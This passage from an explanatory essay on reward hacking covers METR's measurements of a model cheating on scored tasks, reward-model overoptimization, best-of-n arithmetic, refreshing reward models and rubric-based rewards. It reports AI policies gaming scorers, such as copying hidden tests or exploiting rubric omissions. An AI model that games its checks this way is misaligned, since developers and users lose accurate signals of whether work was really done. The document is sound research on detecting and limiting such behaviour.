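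| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools, though it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. The scorers were programs, and nobody was training the model on its results, so the tests give no evidence about how accurate learned reward models are. They do show that a capable optimizer can find high-scoring actions that the score's designers did not intend to allow.

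Giving a policy more possible actions can raise the worst possible error but never lower it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves this by noting that a set of policies includes the worst case of any smaller set it contains. A particular search may miss that case, so more actions do not always lead to more exploitation in practice. The distance a policy moves also does not reliably show how much the reward model overrates it. In an example adapted from the same paper, a policy writes three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the reward model gives only the second a point. Always writing the first output moves the policy 1.1 nats without any overrating. Raising the second output's probability to one half moves the policy only 0.06 nats, but the reward model then overrates it by half a point.

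More precise control can have a similar effect to new kinds of action. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic policy control acceleration more finely, it scored about the same on the flawed reward but lower on the true reward.

Refreshing the reward model can correct such behavior only if labelers see it. A policy that has copied a hidden test may produce a perfect final program, and labelers who compare only final programs would then favor that policy. Labelers would also need to see the policy's actions, which takes longer when a task involves hours of work.

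A penalty for moving away from the original policy works well when that policy almost never cheats. If it already cheats 1% of the time and cheating always earns the top score, best-of-10 raises the rate to nearly 10% and best-of-100 to 63%. Refreshing the reward model with new labels is more likely to help when the original rate is 1%, because a sample of 20,000 responses would contain about 200 cases of cheating. At a rate of one in a million, the sample would probably contain none. The two remedies therefore partly complement each other, since labels can correct common mistakes and a penalty can keep rare ones rare. Neither helps much with common behavior that labelers can't recognize as cheating.

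### Keeping the reward model up to date

Refreshing works best when developers often collect accurate new labels and the reward model learns from them quickly. Wolf and colleagues came close to these conditions in their four rounds, because a fixed gold model supplied labels that never got worse. A reward model could also keep up with the policy more easily if judging a response were easier to learn than writing one.

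*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) develops this argument from a puzzle. In practice, fitting a reward model to preference data and then training a policy on its scores usually works better than fitting a policy directly to the same data, as DPO does. Yet the extra step can't add any information about people's preferences. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, both methods lead to the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions.

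In one test, researchers trained policies with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o preferred the summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time when the policy was trained directly on preference data, and 56.1% of the time when it learned from its own responses, ranked by a reward model. Both methods used the same preference data and loss. With a policy twice as large, the rates were 54.9% and 60.8%.

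The proposed explanation is that the rule for recognizing a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so the reward model learns more from the same data than a policy would. Training the policy on the reward model's scores then limits the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this by removing the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the reward-model route raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward counted how many words matched a hidden reference summary, in order. To learn this rule, a reward model must in effect learn the reference text, which would also make the summary easy to write. The reward-model route gave no improvement in this test.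 The researchers also tested five other explanations and found evidence against each, though they don't claim to have ruled them all out.

The same paper found that a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size in best-of-$n$ with up to 25 samples. If this held generally, reward models would not need to grow as fast as policies. But Raychev and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges kept improving results, even beyond the size of the policy. The results may differ because of the task or the amount of optimization. Best-of-25 selects once and moves at most 2.3 nats from the original policy, while online training repeatedly searches for responses the judge prefers.

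Even if judging is easier to learn, this mainly concerns average accuracy on a dataset, and a stronger optimizer searches for the outputs that the reward model misjudges. The argument also assumes correct labels, so it does not help when people find the outputs hard to judge. The paper predicts that reward models will have a greater advantage in long tasks that need planning, but it did not test such tasks.

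### Moving in small steps

Limiting optimization works best when combined with refreshing the reward model. Suppose developers train a policy to imitate its own best-of-4 responses, and repeat this for five rounds with the same frozen reward model. The best of four best-of-4 responses is a best-of-16 response, so after five rounds a response can be up to $4^5=1{,}024$ times as probable as it was under the original policy. If the reward model's average error on the original policy was 0.01, the upper limit on its expected error on the final policy is about 10.

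If the developers refit the reward model after every round and again reach an average error of 0.01, each new model has to cover only a fourfold change, so the limit is 0.04 in every round. The policy can still move a long way in total, but no single reward model has to remain accurate over the whole distance.

This works only if each refit reaches the same accuracy on the new policy. It also takes five rounds of labeling, when a developer might have hoped for one. A policy can change far more than fourfold if it becomes more capable between rounds, for instance because developers replace the underlying model or give it new tools. Developers would then need new comparisons before any further optimization.

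### Replacing the single score

Developers can also train a pairwise preference model, as Munos and colleagues do, instead of learning one score for each response. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggests that such models may judge better when people's preferences are cyclic. A policy can still exploit them, as happened with the creative-writing judges, which also compared pairs.

When a program can check the result, developers can use a verifiable reward, such as whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. A correct check remains correct for a new policy, no matter whose outputs were used to design it. But a check can leave things untested, which caused both the cheating that METR found and the gap between visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Poetry and advice usually have no such check.

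Rubrics lie between these options. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "cites a source for each figure", that a language model checks a response against. It is easier to inspect than a single score, but a policy can exploit mistakes in the checking or omissions from the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by using stronger models as judges to check the rubric. The trained policy beat the original model when these judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the responses without it. Better checking reduced the preference for the original model but did not eliminate it, so part of the problem was what the rubric omitted.

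One remedy is to update the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses as training proceeds and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that researches questions and writes reports, because a fixed rubric can't reflect evidence the policy finds later. In the best case, a new criterion can correct a whole class of responses at once, while a new comparison covers only two. That should make updates faster, though a person or model still has to notice what is wrong.

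*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such rubrics adapt only to behavior that the policy has already produced, so it simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead tries to limit exploitation by having programs check as many criteria as possible and showing the judging model only the material it needs for each of the others. Both approaches could delay exploitation by a stronger policy, but *RubricArmor* can repair only the flaws that its simulation finds, and a more capable policy may find others.
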